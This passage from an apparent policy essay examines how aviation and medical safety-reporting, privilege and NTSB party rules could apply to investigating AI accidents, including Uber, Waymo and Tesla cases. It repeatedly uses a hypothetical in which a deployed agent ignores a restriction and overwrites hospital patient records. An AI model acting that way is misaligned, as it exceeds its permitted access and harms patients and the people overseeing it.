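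Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, doubts that anybody can reliably see the line. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter of his book *Just Culture*, he imagines a prosecutor who tells staff that they have nothing to fear if they have done nothing wrong, because he knows a wilful violation or negligence when he sees it. "But does he? Does anybody?" Dekker asks. In his view, people attach a label such as "reckless" after the event, so it matters a lot who has the authority to attach it. His restorative alternative starts with the questions of who was hurt, what they need and whose job it is to provide it.

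The SabreTech mechanic is a hard case for Reason's approach. He noticed a hazard, asked about it and followed an instruction to carry on. Some colleagues would call that an honest error, and others would say he should have refused. Dekker's questions would help the bereaved families, but the mechanic could not learn from them whether it was safe to describe the conversation to an investigator. To know that, he would need a rule and somebody he trusted to apply it.

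### What the aviation programmes forgive

US aviation has tried several ways of supplying both. The oldest dates from 1975, when the FAA invited people to report safety problems. It soon handed the job of receiving the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the scheme. Each form has a strip with the reporter's details, which NASA stamps and returns without keeping a copy. NASA then removes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them for enforcement, and it says confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

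The promise does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.

The stamped strip is valuable if the FAA finds out about a violation in some other way. Suppose a pilot flies at the wrong altitude and a controller records it. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot meets all of its conditions:

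- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that a report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The FAA also runs joint programmes with airlines and repair companies, and usually a union. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), employees' reports go to a committee with one member each from the company, the employees' side and the FAA. The committee decides by consensus whether to accept each report. If the members cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides. The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts, as long as the employee completes any corrective action, such as retraining.

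The committee must reject reports that appear to involve crime, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsification, and the FAA can use all of such a report as evidence. The committee must also reject reports of reckless or intentional violations. If it rejects a report only because the conduct was reckless, the FAA may take the basic facts from it, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation. The FAA can still take away the pilot's licence, but it must build its case from evidence other than the pilot's own account.

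The FAA's *Lessons Learned and Best Practices for ERC Members* (2025) defines a reckless person as one who knows that harm will probably result and takes the risk anyway, and a negligent person as one who fails to recognise a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. The joint programmes can therefore protect a good deal of carelessness, as long as it was not deliberate.

Companies get narrower protection. Under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), a company can avoid a civil penalty by reporting its own violation within 24 hours of detecting it and before the FAA learns of it elsewhere. The violation must not be reckless or intentional, or raise doubts about the company's qualifications. The company must also stop the conduct immediately and agree to a lasting fix, including a later audit of whether the fix worked. The FAA ordinarily refuses disclosures made in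 connection with an accident or incident, and it can use everything in a rejected report as evidence.

An AI regulator that copied this programme would encourage developers to report faults they caught early. But it would not protect them if they explained how an agent had already destroyed a customer's files. A company unsure whether its report would qualify might not report at all.

### Two courts, two answers on discovery

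The FAA's promises do not bind people who sue an airline, and federal judges have disagreed about whether claimants can obtain reports made under the joint programmes. The first important case followed the crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, which killed 159 people. The airline withheld 23 documents that came from its pilot reporting programme, an early version of the FAA's scheme.

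In *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (1997), a federal judge in Florida refused to treat the documents as privileged self-criticism, because the airline had shared them with the FAA and the pilots' union. But he created a new, qualified privilege for the programme because he accepted that pilots would hesitate to report, and airlines to investigate, if claimants could use the results. Courts would then gain little from ordering disclosure, because there might be no reports to disclose. He thought removing pilots' names was not enough, because the prospect of litigation would still affect what they wrote. Claimants could overcome the privilege only by showing that they had a specific need for the documents and could not get the information elsewhere.

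The claimants warned that airlines might put every awkward fact into the protected programme, so that nobody could prove the airlines had known of a danger. The judge called this concern legitimate but expected serious errors to leave traces in the records of controllers, regulators or the airline. The judge's reasoning would apply less well to an AI developer, whose near misses may leave no trace outside the company.

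Eleven years later, a Kentucky court reached the opposite conclusion. A Comair jet had crashed at Lexington in August 2006, killing 49 people, and the claimants wanted the airline's safety reports. In *In re Air Crash at Lexington, Kentucky, August 27, 2006* (2008), Judge Karl Forester upheld an order to hand them over. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) explains that the law Comair relied on restricts what the FAA may release to the general public, but does not stop a court from ordering disclosure to litigants who must keep the material confidential. Forester thought the Cali decision was little help to Comair because it predated an FAA regulation expressly allowing disclosure by court order.

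Comair argued that without a privilege the reporting programme would "wither and die". Southwest Airlines, a pilots' union and the FAA filed briefs warning of the damage, according to Claims Journal (2008). Forester told them to take the argument to Congress or the FAA. AIN (2008) reported that Comair handed over the reports the following month.

The programme continued, and the FAA was still issuing guidance for it in 2025. That doesn't show that pilots remained candid, since they could keep filing reports while leaving more out of them. Better evidence is needed to tell whether legal protection makes people more candid. The rulings do show the danger of leaving judges to decide whether reports are privileged. Both came from trial courts, so neither binds the rest of the country, and an employee deciding whether to report cannot know where the next lawsuit will be. Lawmakers who want AI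 incident reports to be privileged would do better to say so in the statute and specify when a court can order disclosure.

### When managers accept a known risk

Aviation's protections suit people who make unintentional mistakes. A pilot who sets the wrong altitude did not mean to, and the airline would learn very little from punishing the pilot. An AI failure may instead begin with a deliberate decision. For example, testers might find that an agent sometimes ignores a restriction, and managers might read the results, decide that the failures are rare enough, and release it. Any damage the agent later did would come from a risk the managers knowingly accepted, even though they did not want the harm.

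It can be hard to tell whether such a choice is negligent or reckless. In the hospital example, if no manager read the engineer's March memo describing the agent's fault, the company was probably negligent at worst, and aviation's definition of recklessness would not exclude it. If managers read the memo and left the agent running, the test under the FAA's guidance would be whether they had departed from an "established risk control" in gross disregard for safety. These controls can come from regulations or from the company's own policies. Leaving the agent running would break a control if the developer's policy required it to suspend faulty agents, but might not break any if it had no such policy. AI developers have far fewer regulations than airlines to fill that gap, so applying the test to them unchanged would reward companies for writing fewer safety rules. Lawmakers would need to set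 some minimum controls first.

Denying protection to all deliberate decisions would be too strict. Every release involves accepting some known risk, so the exclusion would cover exactly the decisions that investigators most need managers to explain. SKYbrary's *Just Culture Manifesto*, which addresses managers as well as front-line staff, would withhold protection only for intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence. But a committee like the FAA's could not easily apply that test to managers. The company's representative would be judging the company's own leadership, so an outsider would have to decide.

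A more basic objection is that an inquiry without blame can hide culpability. The ValuJet report gives this some support. Its probable-cause statement cites the FAA's failure to require fire protection, but not who made that decision or whether the reasons were good. An AI board could write that a developer "released the agent with a known fault" and stop there. If the law also protected the managers' interviews from disclosure, the public might never find out whether they had weighed the danger carefully or dismissed it to meet a launch date. But the NTSB did state that it had recommended the equipment eight years before the crash. A board can report the warning, its date and what the company did next without deciding whether anyone deserves punishment, and other people would judge culpability from those facts.

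Defenders of no-blame inquiries reply that judging culpability is a job for prosecutors or regulators, who can gather evidence independently and act on it, as the SabreTech case shows. The results can be uneven, however. The NTSB had named a repair company, an airline and a regulator as causes in that case, but the indictment covered only the repair company and three of its employees. Prosecutors may find it easier to prove what happened to a box in a hangar than to prove that a distant decision about supervision or equipment was a crime.

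Independent evidence would also be harder to find. When the FAA learns only a date and a flight number from a rejected report, it can get the rest from air traffic control. An AI regulator that learned only a date and an account number would probably have to go back to the developer. It could build a case without the protected interviews only if the law required the developer to keep its transcripts, test results and release approvals and to give them to enforcers on demand. The investigators would also have to keep the interviews from the enforcers. That separation would partly address Arlen and Kraakman's doubt that companies would trust officials, because the officials deciding whether to punish a company would never have read what its managers said.

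## Letting the company take part in the investigation

When a company holds most of the evidence, investigators may learn more by working beside its engineers than by sending it questions. For decades, the NTSB has named the airline, the manufacturer and other organisations involved in a crash as parties to the investigation, and their specialists help its own staff establish the facts. The Board could hardly manage without them. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, its staff of about 400 investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, and another 500 accidents in other forms of transport. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*, a single major air crash can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties.

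Victims may later sue many of those parties over the same crash. The rules are therefore meant to let investigators use the companies' knowledge without letting the companies control the conclusions.

### Who can join, and on what terms

Under section 831.11 in title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB's investigator in charge can invite organisations to join the investigation if their employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and they can lend qualified technical staff. Only the FAA has a right to join. Where practicable, a company must not send anyone who was directly involved in the accident.

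The company also cannot send a lawyer, or anyone who represents claimants or insurers, to take part in the investigation. A lawyer defending the company has a duty to protect it, which would make it hard to volunteer facts that damage it. Witnesses can still bring a lawyer to an interview, but the lawyer may not add to their answers or argue for their employer.

Company representatives sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. They acknowledge that no party may withhold relevant information, and they certify that they are taking part to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for litigation. They also promise that neither they nor their employer will claim in a lawsuit that anything they received through the investigation is privileged. The form states that the facts may be used in litigation, so signing it does not protect a company from claimants.

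The agreement also covers the company's own inquiries. If a party reviews its procedures because of the accident, it must tell the investigator in charge and hand over the findings, including any that are privileged. The party marks the privileged passages, and the Board decides whether the investigation requires making them public. In the hospital example, a developer that became a party would have to hand over the engineer's March memo and the findings of any review it carried out after the agent corrupted the records. A company's chief lawyer might well advise against joining because of this requirement alone.

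Parties also must not comment publicly on possible causes until the Board adopts its final report, which can take more than a year. They need approval from the investigator in charge to release information from the investigation before the Board does. They can share it within the company with people who need it to deal with a safety problem, but they must tell the investigator in charge about any planned improvement before making it.

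### How the groups establish the facts

The investigator in charge divides the work among groups, each responsible for one aspect of the accident, such as the weather or the witnesses. An NTSB employee chairs each group. Parties supply members only to groups that need their expertise, and the Board almost never lets them send outside consultants instead of their own staff.

At the scene, each group compiles a set of notes, which every member reviews and signs before leaving. Members who disagree with something still sign, but write down their objection. All members must report what they find to the chair before they tell their own company. The chair later writes the group's factual report and sends the members a draft. They can dispute its accuracy, if necessary at a formal technical review, but the chair decides the final text.

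The NTSB's staff then analyse the facts without the parties. Any party can propose findings, a probable cause and recommendations to the Board, but only the Board decides the probable cause. The Board asks each party that submits proposals to send copies to the other parties.

An AI board could investigate the hospital accident in the same way. One group, with an engineer from the developer, an administrator from the hospital and somebody from the records software company, might reconstruct what the agent did. The engineer could explain an obscure log entry, and the administrator could point out that its timestamp did not match the hospital's logs. Both would sign the notes. The developer could later argue in writing that the hospital had given the agent too much access, but its engineer would not take part when the board's staff assessed that argument.

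### What each side gains

Within days, investigators get help from people who know the equipment. The companies get information early enough to act on it. An airline might learn that a part had cracked and inspect the rest of its fleet months before the Board published anything. Companies can also correct mistakes in the factual reports. Those reports are admissible in damages suits, unlike the Board's conclusions, so an uncorrected error could be expensive.

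Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much the other parties know. Party status would oblige the hospital's developer to disclose the March memo, and disclosure would cost it an expected $6 million more than silence. Suppose the developer has installed the same agent in 20 other hospitals. Each has a 2 per cent chance of a similar accident before the board reports, and each accident would cost the developer $24 million. The expected cost is 20 × 0.02 × $24 million, or $9.6 million. If evidence from the other parties let the developer prevent three-quarters of those accidents, joining would save it $7.2 million, more than the memo would cost. If their evidence prevented only half, joining would save $4.8 million, and on these figures the developer would do better to stay out and answer subpoenas.

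Taking part saves the developer only the cost of accidents that it could not have prevented using its own records. AI companies therefore have less to gain than aircraft makers, which need the airline's maintenance records and the engine maker's test history. An AI developer may already have nearly everything it needs to diagnose the fault, and so have little reason to give up its memo to see what others have. It would gain more if customers had run the agent on their own systems and kept the logs.

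Participation also takes up experts' time. AIN's *A glimpse at how NTSB conducts investigations* (2007) reported that about half of small operators' representatives cannot keep to the schedule, and that the NTSB usually does not allow substitutes. An AI start-up might have only one engineer who fully understands an agent, and that engineer would also have to repair it.

### What UPS, Tesla and Boeing lost

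The NTSB can subpoena evidence and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, but its maximum fine in 2022 was only $1,850. Its more distinctive sanction, which it seldom uses, is to remove a party from the investigation. Silicon Republic gives the example of the air traffic controllers' union, which the NTSB removed in 2009 from its investigation of a mid-air collision over the Hudson River.

In August 2013 a UPS cargo plane crashed while approaching Birmingham, Alabama, and both pilots died. A year later, the pilots' union issued a press release that mentioned the crash and the role of fatigue, and called for an end to cargo airlines' exemption from pilot rest rules. UPS replied with its own analysis. Neither had consulted the NTSB, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, and the Board removed both from the investigation. They lost little by being removed, because the investigative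 groups had already done most of their work. The Board met to determine the cause about two weeks later, on 9 September 2014, according to the NTSB's *Crash During a Nighttime Nonprecision Instrument Approach to Landing* (2014).

Tesla lost its party status much earlier in an investigation. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system crashed in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, Walter Huang. Tesla published data from the crash. On 6 April, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, phoned Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to explain the rules, and Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party. A few days later, Tesla issued a statement blaming Huang for not paying attention. In a letter to Musk, the NTSB (2018) called the statement incomplete and speculative, and confirmed that it had revoked Tesla's status.

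Tesla said it had withdrawn before the Board removed it. *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) reported that it did so to pre-empt its removal, and that leaving freed it to release information that might influence public opinion. But it risked losing early access to what investigators found, according to *Tesla, NTSB clash over Autopilot investigation* (The Express Tribune, 2018). It remained a party to two other NTSB investigations of its cars, and the Board still expected it to answer requests for data, according to *Tesla banned from NTSB investigation of TeslaX fatal crash due to violations* (AutoConnectedCar, 2018). The Board completed the Mountain View investigation in 2020 and found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane towards a barrier and that Huang, probably distracted by a game on his phone, had not reacted.

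Removal is a weak threat to a company in Tesla's position. Tesla already had the car's data and engineers who could read it, and it cared what the public thought of Autopilot. An AI developer whose product's reputation was at stake might make the same choice.

The NTSB used a different penalty against Boeing. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused door opening, blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Boeing became a party to the investigation two days later, but this did not make the company forthcoming. In March the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had still not named everyone on the team that worked on its doors. Boeing replied that it had given some names early on, and it then supplied the full list.

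On 25 June, Boeing executive Elizabeth Lund discussed the investigation at a press briefing and suggested possible causes. Two days later, in a letter to Boeing's chief executive, the NTSB (2024) said that some of what she had told reporters was inaccurate or new to the investigators. It also objected that Boeing had described the investigation as a search for the individual responsible for the work on the door plug, when the Board was looking for a cause, not somebody to blame.

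Boeing stayed a party, but it could no longer see the information the investigation was producing. It also lost the right to question other participants at a public hearing in August, and the Board said it would subpoena Boeing's witnesses. Boeing apologised, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *NTSB sanctions Boeing over release of 737 MAX investigation details* (2024).

This penalty would suit AI investigations better than removal. The developer would lose what it had hoped to gain, but it would still be bound by the agreement and have to keep supplying evidence. Investigators who expelled a developer might lose the only people able to explain its system.

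The NTSB also notified the Justice Department of Boeing's disclosures. According to Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024), the department's fraud division was then examining whether Boeing had broken a 2021 settlement over two fatal crashes. The Board's complaint was about the press briefing, not anything Boeing had admitted to investigators. Even so, a company deciding how much to tell a safety board will notice if the board is also in touch with prosecutors investigating the company.

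UPS, its pilots, Tesla and Boeing all got into trouble mainly for talking in public, which is easy to detect. It is much harder to catch a party that keeps quiet about an old test result, and the threat of removal from the investigation is useless if investigators never find out.

### Investigators who may become defendants

After TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York in 1996, investigators suspected that vapour had ignited in its centre fuel tank. Boeing, which was a party to the investigation, told the NTSB that it had no studies proving or disproving this. It later emerged that the company had studied the problem on military versions of the 747. The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, asked the research organisation RAND to examine the Board's methods, including what Salon (1999) described as its use of "potential defendants as key information suppliers".

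RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) used quantitative and qualitative research to study the Board's staffing, procedures and use of parties. It concluded that the party system worked well under most circumstances, but that its conflicts of interest could damage an investigation or make people doubt its integrity. It also found that the Board lacked training, equipment and facilities. These weaknesses make the conflicts more dangerous, because an overstretched investigator is less able to tell when a company's explanation is incomplete.

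RAND's verdict is an informed judgement of how the system operates, not a measurement of how often parties withhold information. The TWA study came to light, but nobody knows how many similar studies have stayed hidden.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, a 2007 briefing for Congress, reports that RAND linked growing concern about the conflict to rising losses from major crashes and to the importance of the Board's findings in litigation. Lawyers can use those findings to decide whom to sue and what to demand in a settlement.

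RAND's main remedy was to bring in specialists who had no stake in the outcome. It recommended that the NTSB survey government laboratories, universities and independent companies, sign agreements with them, and make their experts full members of the investigation alongside the parties. It also recommended better training and staffing for the NTSB. By 2007 the NTSB had a formal agreement with NASA and close ties to several military laboratories, and it regularly consulted academics. But the Congressional Research Service found that outsiders still mostly played a supporting role.

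Independent experts would not stop companies from lobbying the Board's members after the technical work is finished. American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in November 2001 after its tail fin broke off. Ellen Engleman Conners, a former chair of the Board, said the airline and Airbus had put intense pressure on members over the report's wording. She thought the lobbying had delayed the investigation without changing the result. But the Board then voted, with two members dissenting, to reverse the order in which its staff had listed the causes. This put more emphasis on Airbus's rudder controls and less on the airline's pilot training.

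Lobbying may have swayed the vote, but the Board may also have adopted the new order to match its latest recommendations, which concerned the rudder. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. An AI board could reduce such suspicion by publishing its staff's proposed findings and a record of every contact between its members and the companies.

### What families and foreign investigators get

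People who have lost a relative have no equivalent role. AVweb's *NTSB Accident Investigations* complains that survivors, who care most about the result, never become parties. The rules make it hard for them to join, since a party must contribute technical staff and nobody who represents claimants can take part. NTSB specialists help families after major disasters, and investigators can brief the families, but a briefing does not let them question a manufacturer's account while the group is still writing its notes.

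The Board has good reason to exclude claimants, because companies would say much less in front of somebody who was suing them. But the manufacturer may also have a financial interest in the outcome, and it gets to comment on the draft. The process could be fairer to families if they could submit questions for an independent expert in the group to ask. The expert would have no claim to pursue and would not have to answer the family until the facts were public. RAND's more limited proposal was to let claimants ask the Board to reconsider its findings if a lawsuit turned up new evidence about the cause.

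Under Annex 13, the country where a plane crashes normally runs the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or built, and where its operator is based, can each appoint an accredited representative. They can examine the wreckage, see the relevant evidence and suggest questions for witnesses. They can also bring technical advisers, often from the manufacturer. When an American-built plane crashes abroad, the NTSB acts as the US representative, and the manufacturer's engineers work under its direction.

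Countries whose citizens died can also send an expert, but that expert gets less access than the aircraft's builders. The expert's rights include visiting the scene and seeing facts that the investigators have cleared for release.

Accredited representatives give investigators a way to get information from foreign companies, which AI investigators will also need. A hospital in Norway might use an agent built in California, and Norwegian investigators could not easily compel the developer to explain it. If both countries agreed to an arrangement like Annex 13, an American investigator could bring the developer's engineers into the Norwegian inquiry and supervise them. The Norwegians could then rely on a government body as well as on the company's goodwill.

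Australia gives companies a later and smaller role. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau sends a confidential draft of its report to "directly involved parties" and considers their comments before publishing. These parties are people and organisations that were involved in the accident, may have influenced it, or whose reputations the report could damage. Anyone who discloses the draft without permission commits an offence.

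Unlike American parties, Australian parties can challenge the investigators' analysis as well as the facts. An individual engineer can also respond separately from the employer, which matters if the company tries to blame the engineer. Commenting on a draft would take an AI start-up days instead of months. But with an AI system, investigators would most need help working out what the evidence means, and they have to do that before they write the draft.

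### Depending on the driverless-car companies

The NTSB has already applied its methods to a form of AI. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator behind the wheel had been watching her phone.

Data from Uber's system showed that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she was about to cross the car's path. Investigators could not have learned any of this from physical evidence on the road.

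The Board also relied on Uber to explain the design. Its preliminary report said that, according to Uber, emergency braking was switched off while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour, and the operator was supposed to intervene. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software and told investigators that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. An outsider could not easily repeat that test without Uber's software.

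Investigators could check other parts of the story independently. A camera inside the car had filmed the operator, and a streaming service's records showed what had been playing on her phone. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its own emergency braking would have performed if Uber's system had not disabled it. The car would have missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations. Volvo wanted to defend its brakes, but its interest differed from Uber's, so its tests gave investigators a second source of evidence on Uber's decision to turn those brakes off.

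The Board criticized Uber even though the company had helped with the investigation. In 2019 it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture.

Uber may have risked less by being candid than most companies would. It settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so whatever it told the Board afterwards could hardly increase what it paid them. In March 2019 a local prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The case shows that a company can explain its software in detail to a safety board, but not that it would do so with a large claim pending.

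In January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, whose cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Waymo had already recalled its software in December to fix the problem, but the school district reported further violations, which cameras on its buses had recorded. Without that footage, the public would have had to rely on Waymo's own account of whether the repair had worked.

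The cameras show that a car passed a bus, but not why. The software might have failed to recognise the bus or misread its flashing lights. Waymo's cars can also send questions to remote workers, one of whom might have given a wrong answer. These faults need different repairs, and investigators need Waymo's logs to tell which one occurred. They also need to know that the logs are complete, because companies have left out important facts before. In 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise failed to tell regulators plainly that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

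Interpretation can be harder to check than data. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and federal investigators opened an inquiry. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. Sensor records and video can confirm the car's speed. The figure for the human driver depends on assumptions about when a person would have seen the child, how quickly they would have reacted, and whether they would have been driving at 17 miles per hour outside a school. A safety board would need its own specialists to vary those assumptions and see whether the car still did better.

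### When the other experts work for rivals

Defenders of the party system told Salon that if everybody has a conflict of interest, the findings are balanced. An engine maker will object if an aircraft manufacturer wrongly blames the engine, and its engineers can explain why the manufacturer is wrong. The parties to an AI investigation might be less able to check one another's claims. In the hospital example, the hospital and the maker of the records software could challenge the developer's claims about who had given the agent access to which files, but neither would know how the developer had trained the agent or whether that training had made it more likely to ignore a restriction.

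Many of the people qualified to judge this are employed by competing developers. Section 831.11 would exclude those competitors because their products were not involved in the accident. Lawmakers could write a looser rule for AI, but a rival would have reason to exaggerate the fault and might learn valuable secrets. The NTSB can show one party's confidential information to the others during an investigation, although it tries to limit how far the information spreads. Aircraft makers can tolerate this partly because their fellow parties are often suppliers and customers. A developer would be much less willing to explain its training methods in front of a direct competitor.

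RAND's remedy suits this problem better than the one RAND designed it for. An AI board could recruit specialists from universities, government institutes and independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit to which OpenAI gave access in 2026. Some of these people will have worked for a developer, or hope to, and some of their organisations depend on developers for access to models. The board would have to ask about such ties and exclude from the group anyone with a recent connection to the company or a close rival.

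The outsiders would also need to test the system themselves. The NTSB has exclusive authority to decide when and how anyone tests the evidence in its investigations, and an AI board should have the same power over the model. Suppose the developer said its agent had overwritten the patient records because the hospital's instructions were ambiguous. An independent specialist could run the same version of the agent a thousand times on copies of the files, half with the original instructions and half with clear ones. If it overwrote records equally often either way, the developer's explanation would be wrong, or at least incomplete. The developer's engineers would still have to help set up the test, but the result would not depend on their opinion of what went wrong.

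## Confidential review of medical errors

When a patient dies in hospital, the doctors who review the death usually publish nothing, and the hospital can often refuse to show the family what they wrote. This peer-review privilege can cover an organisation's own analysis of its mistake. Section 1154(b) keeps the NTSB's published conclusions about a plane crash out of damages suits, but it leaves an organisation's own analysis open to discovery.

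### The doctors' meetings in Bredice

Frank Bredice died at Doctors Hospital in Washington in December 1966. The plaintiff in the malpractice suit that followed asked for the minutes and reports of any hospital committee that had discussed the death. Judge Corcoran refused the request in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970).

The committees were following the standards of the national body that accredited hospitals, which called for medical staff to meet at least monthly and discuss selected deaths, infections, complications and mistaken diagnoses. The doctors took part on the understanding that their discussions were confidential. Corcoran thought they would not criticise a colleague's work if a lawyer might later quote them against that colleague, and that allowing discovery "would result in terminating such deliberations." He also considered later opinions about the treatment irrelevant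 to the lawsuit. The privilege he recognised was qualified, so a claimant could overcome it by showing extraordinary circumstances.

Corcoran's warning was a prediction, made after hearing testimony from one doctor. It was probably too strong, because a hospital that stopped holding the meetings would have risked its accreditation. More likely, the meetings would have continued but the doctors would have said less, which is harder for a court to notice.

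Other courts did not have to follow him. One federal judge discussed *Bredice* in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order Compelling Production* but still ordered a hospital to hand over an infection-control report. Most of the protection now comes from statutes. By 2013, all 50 states and the District of Columbia protected peer-review materials to some degree, according to the Federal Bar Association (2013).

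The statutes vary widely. The District of Columbia's 1981 version, quoted in *Spinks v. Children's Hospital National Medical Center*, covered a committee's minutes, analyses and findings, but not health records or statements to the committee. A nurse's account of a death was therefore open to discovery, even though the doctors' opinion of that account was protected. Kentucky's privilege did not apply in malpractice suits until the legislature changed it.

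### Protecting reviewers from lawsuits

Congress dealt with a different fear in the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986. A review can end with a hospital restricting a doctor's right to practise there, and the doctor may then sue the colleagues who took part. The Act shields those colleagues from damages if they reasonably believed they were furthering good care, made a reasonable effort to find the facts, gave the doctor adequate notice and a fair procedure, and reasonably believed that the facts justified their decision. The shield does not apply to civil-rights claims.

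The immunity Congress gave peer reviewers can protect them from damages, but it does not make their records privileged, so a court may still order the minutes of a review to be handed over. In *Virmani v. Novant Health* (2001), a federal appeals court declined to recognise a federal privilege for such records. Ashutosh Virmani, an obstetrician, had lost his right to practise at two North Carolina hospitals and sought the peer-review records in a discrimination suit against their owner, Novant.

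Immunity from damages on the 1986 model would do little for candour at an AI company. An engineer who criticises a release decision has little reason to expect a lawsuit from the manager who made it. She is more likely to worry about her job and about customers' lawyers reading her criticism to a jury, and the immunity would not protect her from either.

### How an analysis becomes privileged

State peer-review laws mostly protected committees that judged clinicians inside one hospital. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year, and it blamed most errors on faulty systems rather than reckless individuals. Hospitals could find such faults faster by comparing cases, but a hospital that shared its analysis risked creating evidence against itself. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement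 Act of 2005, which set up a voluntary programme for sharing information, according to the Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008).

The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, sets out a sequence of steps. Suppose a nurse mistypes a number on an infusion pump and a patient receives ten times the intended dose.

1. Before the accident, the hospital has signed a contract with a patient safety organisation that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has listed. The organisation's main activity must be improving patient safety. It needs qualified staff and contracts with more than one healthcare provider, and it cannot be a health insurer.
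2. The hospital runs a "patient safety evaluation system", the Act's name for collecting and analysing information in order to report it. Within that system, staff interview the nurse, test the pump and write an analysis of the cause.
3. The hospital sends the analysis to the organisation. If it could help to improve care, it is now "patient safety work product". The hospital's deliberations within the system count too, as does the organisation's own work on the case.
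4. The work product is privileged. Claimants cannot obtain it through discovery, regulators cannot subpoena it, journalists cannot get it under freedom-of-information laws, and courts and disciplinary bodies cannot admit it as evidence.
5. It is also confidential, so the people who hold it must not volunteer it either. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses material that identifies a provider or patient faces a civil penalty, which the statute originally capped at $10,000 for each violation.

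The organisation can then compare the overdose with similar reports from other hospitals and might discover that nurses keep making the same mistake on the same pump. It can also send reports, stripped of identifying details, to a national network of databases used to look for trends.

The Act also protects the nurse from her employer. The hospital may not fire her, refuse her a promotion or give her a bad evaluation for accreditation or licensing because she reported in good faith, and she can sue for reinstatement and back pay. A state-owned hospital cannot claim the privilege unless the state has consented to such suits. Lawmakers could likewise let an AI developer claim a privilege for its safety reviews only if its engineers can enforce protection against retaliation.

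### Exceptions and original records

Prosecutors can use the work product only after a judge has examined it in private and found that it contains evidence of a crime, that it matters to the case, and that the evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The SabreTech mechanic had no comparable assurance when the NTSB investigated the ValuJet crash. The privilege also doesn't apply if every provider identified in the material agrees to its release, or if an employee needs it to prove retaliation.

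Other exceptions lift the confidentiality but leave the privilege in place. A hospital may give work product to the Food and Drug Administration, to its accreditor or, under certain conditions, to researchers. Anyone who reasonably believes the police need it to enforce the criminal law may give it to them, but prosecutors still need the judge's findings before they can use it as evidence.

The patient's medical record is never work product. Neither are billing and discharge information, other original records, or anything the hospital collected or kept separately from the evaluation system. Sending a copy to the safety organisation doesn't change this. In the overdose case, the family could still get the chart showing the dose and time. They could also get an email from the previous year in which a pharmacist complained about the pump, because the email existed before the review.

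Without this rule, a hospital could make any damaging document secret by sending it to the safety organisation. Congress wanted to encourage analyses that hospitals would otherwise be afraid to write, without taking away evidence that patients and regulators could already obtain. This compromise is sensible as long as people can tell original records from new analyses, but lawyers have argued for more than a decade about how to distinguish them.

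### One nurse's report in Kentucky

Luvetta Goff died after complications during back surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital in January 2011. A surgical nurse filed an incident report the same day. Staff could file these reports only through a web-based system supplied by the hospital's patient safety organisation, which automatically received every report within 45 days. When Goff's estate sued and asked for the nurse's report, the surgeons claimed the federal privilege.

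Kentucky requires hospitals to keep reports of incident investigations. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Justice Scott concluded that a hospital cannot make information privileged by storing it only in the protected system if the state requires the hospital to record it. In his view, a trial judge should read the report in private and release whatever a state-required report would normally contain. But he rejected the lower court's view that the privilege covers only self-critical passages, because the Act also applies to data that support an analysis.

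Justice Abramson agreed in her dissent that patients were entitled to the information the state required, but she thought they should get it from the hospital's ordinary records. She warned that hospitals would be less willing to take part if judges could search the protected system in every dispute. But this hospital apparently had no ordinary incident report for patients to obtain.

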